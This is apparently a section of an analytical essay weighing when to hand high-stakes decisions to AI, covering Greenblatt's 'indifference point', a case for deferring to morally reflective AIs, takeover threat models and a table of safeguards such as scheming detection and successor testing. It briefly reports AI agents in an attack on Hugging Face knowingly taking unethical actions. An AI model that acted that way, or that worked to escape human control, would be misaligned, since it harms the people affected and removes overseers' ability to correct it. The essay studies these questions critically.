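In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt defines the "indifference point" as the point where deferring to AI becomes better than the alternatives. He warns that deferring at that point may eventually be extremely risky, because the alternatives get worse as time runs out. The point also depends on whether the developer can persuade others to act differently. A developer with clear evidence of danger might use it to win support for a pause, and would then no longer need to take the risk.

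This reasoning can justify too much. Two companies might each sincerely believe that the other is careless, and both hand over control early to stop the other from going first. The bad alternative would then exist partly because both were trying to avoid it. Both would have a better option if they could check each other's promises to wait.

Greenblatt worries about a different bias. A developer may keep putting off handing over power because it sounds frightening, yet go on building more powerful systems because that sounds more ordinary. By the time it hands over power, the systems will be harder to trust. He also doubts that developers should wait for smarter systems to finish the work sooner. If people need months to make any handoff safe, it hardly matters whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as they do.

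The strength of objections to an AI's judgement also depends on the baseline. Some people doubt that AI systems could make good decisions about safety, since human experts disagree so much. Greenblatt replies that human researchers would have the same problem if they did the work themselves. The objection may still show that the overall risk is high, but it is only a reason to prefer plans that don't rely on today's researchers either, such as making people more intelligent first.

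Without a handoff, a small group might use obedient AI to rule the world. In his post for Forethought, Davidson suggests that such rulers might treat people decently, because people often behave badly to gain power or wealth, and someone who already had both would have less reason to. But he tentatively believes that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. If he is right, and human takeover is the likely alternative to a handoff, then a failed handoff is less bad by comparison.

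Avoiding a disaster doesn't guarantee a good future. MacAskill points out that a world that narrowly escapes extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated and vulnerable. The earlier estimate that preventing misaligned successors would avoid 69 per cent of the loss assumes that everything goes well afterwards, so it is too optimistic.

### The cost of keeping humans in charge

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that human control, which most arguments about handoff treat as the safe choice, could waste most of the future. The essay, a personal guest post in Forethought's newsletter, favours eventually letting AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, provided they are aligned and willing to change their values after careful thought.

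The argument is that such systems could be more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions, and fast enough to keep up with a rapidly changing world. AI advisers wouldn't be enough, because people often ignore moral advice they find strange or inconvenient. Letting humans overrule a wiser AI would be like giving an amateur a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the optimal world, someone directs resources according to the right values. In the compromise world, resources are used according to a fair compromise between reasonable moral views. In the unguided world, which is the expected result of continued human control, nobody directs resources towards any particular moral goal. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise world is worth less than 10 per cent of the optimal world, and the unguided world less than 10 per cent of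 the compromise world.

An unguided world would then have less than 1 per cent of the optimal world's value. This figure should not be combined with the worked example's loss of 0.9 for a misaligned takeover, because the two numbers come from different views. Combining them would imply that people should hope for a takeover, since ordinary human control would lose more than 0.99. If nearly all value depends on somebody deliberately pursuing what is good, an AI that pursues something else should also score close to zero.

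The guesses could also justify reckless handoffs. If a successful handoff is worth 1, a failed one 0 and human control 0.01, a handoff with a 98 per cent chance of failure would still have twice the expected value of human control. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend this. The essay calls for systems with stable preferences, skill at philosophy, vastly superior intelligence, a record of good decisions on smaller matters and no desire to lock in their present values, along with strong evidence that they aren't scheming. It says people should wait until they are sure they have solved alignment, "or unless the alternative is worse".

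That exception leads back to Greenblatt's problem, but high stakes are usually a reason to wait. If reachable resources disappear over about ten billion years, a century's delay would lose roughly one hundred-millionth of them. Raising the chance of a good handoff by one percentage point would be worth far more, as long as waiting didn't make a handoff impossible. Bentham's Bulldog worries that waiting might do this, since measures to keep AI out of government could outlast their purpose.

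The essay reasonably answers the objection that handing over power is irreversible by noting that human control can also lead to permanent mistakes, and that people have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an early handoff should include a legal way for humans to take power back, similar to a constitutional convention. But human control is easier to reverse, because people who keep power can still hand it over later, while people who have given it to a much more capable system can get it back only if the system lets them.

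The claim that today's AI systems are already "nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people" looks weaker than it did when the essay appeared in June 2026. During the attack on Hugging Face the following month, OpenAI's agents recognised that their actions were unethical but took them anyway. The comparison with Carlsen is also flawed, because anybody can see who won a chess game but not who is right about ethics.

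Better testing also won't settle the moral disagreement over whether digital minds should have political rights. Granting those rights is one of the essay's preferred routes to handoff, since digital minds would eventually outnumber human voters. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the same possibility as a potential disaster. A world controlled by digital voters might lose almost everything worthwhile if human values have a special importance, but if they don't, denying digital minds a vote could be one of the worst injustices in history.

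### Which safeguard matters most

Each view favours a different use of limited time and money:

| View | Safeguard that matters most |
|---|---|
| A takeover loses nearly everything | Detecting scheming, and limiting what AI systems can reach |
| A takeover might lose only half, depending on the AI's values | Training AI systems to have good values as well as to accept correction |
| Most takeovers come through successors | Independent tests each time AI systems build the next generation |
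| Damage to judgement could be permanent | Sources of information that don't all depend on the same AI, and delays before irreversible decisions |
| Moderate harms combine into a catastrophe | Spare capacity in governments, hospitals and other institutions |
| Only people now alive matter | Preventing a deadly takeover without long delays to medical progress |
| A careless developer would go first | Agreements between developers that others can check |
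| Human control would waste most of the future | AI systems that reason well about ethics, and handoffs that people can reverse |

Training for good values is useful partly because it might help even if everything else fails. In a post for Forethought, Davidson suggests training a programming AI in a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers. Assessors would sometimes check whether it had been kind and honest. He thinks this would make the AI less likely to attempt a takeover, and more likely to create a good future if it succeeded.

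Better testing of successors has a large effect in the worked example. If tests turned ten percentage points of the takeovers into faults that people caught, the expected loss from a misaligned successor would fall by

0.1 × (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.088

Turning every case in which the successor would damage human judgement into a caught fault would reduce the expected loss by only 0.038. If the damage were permanent and carried a loss of 0.9, the two safeguards would be equally valuable for each case they prevented.

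Some of the safeguards conflict. A long delay gives people time to test successors and recover from bad advice, but people who are ill now might die before AI could help cure them. Someone who cares only about people alive today could reasonably accept more risk than someone who cares about the next billion years. A delay is also harder to justify if a careless rival will use it to catch up. Agreements between developers would remove much of this last problem, because a company that trusted its rivals to wait could spend the time on testing.

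A legal right to take power back from AI systems conflicts with very little, but people would need sound judgement to know when to use it. If they got all their information from those systems, they might never see a reason to use it.
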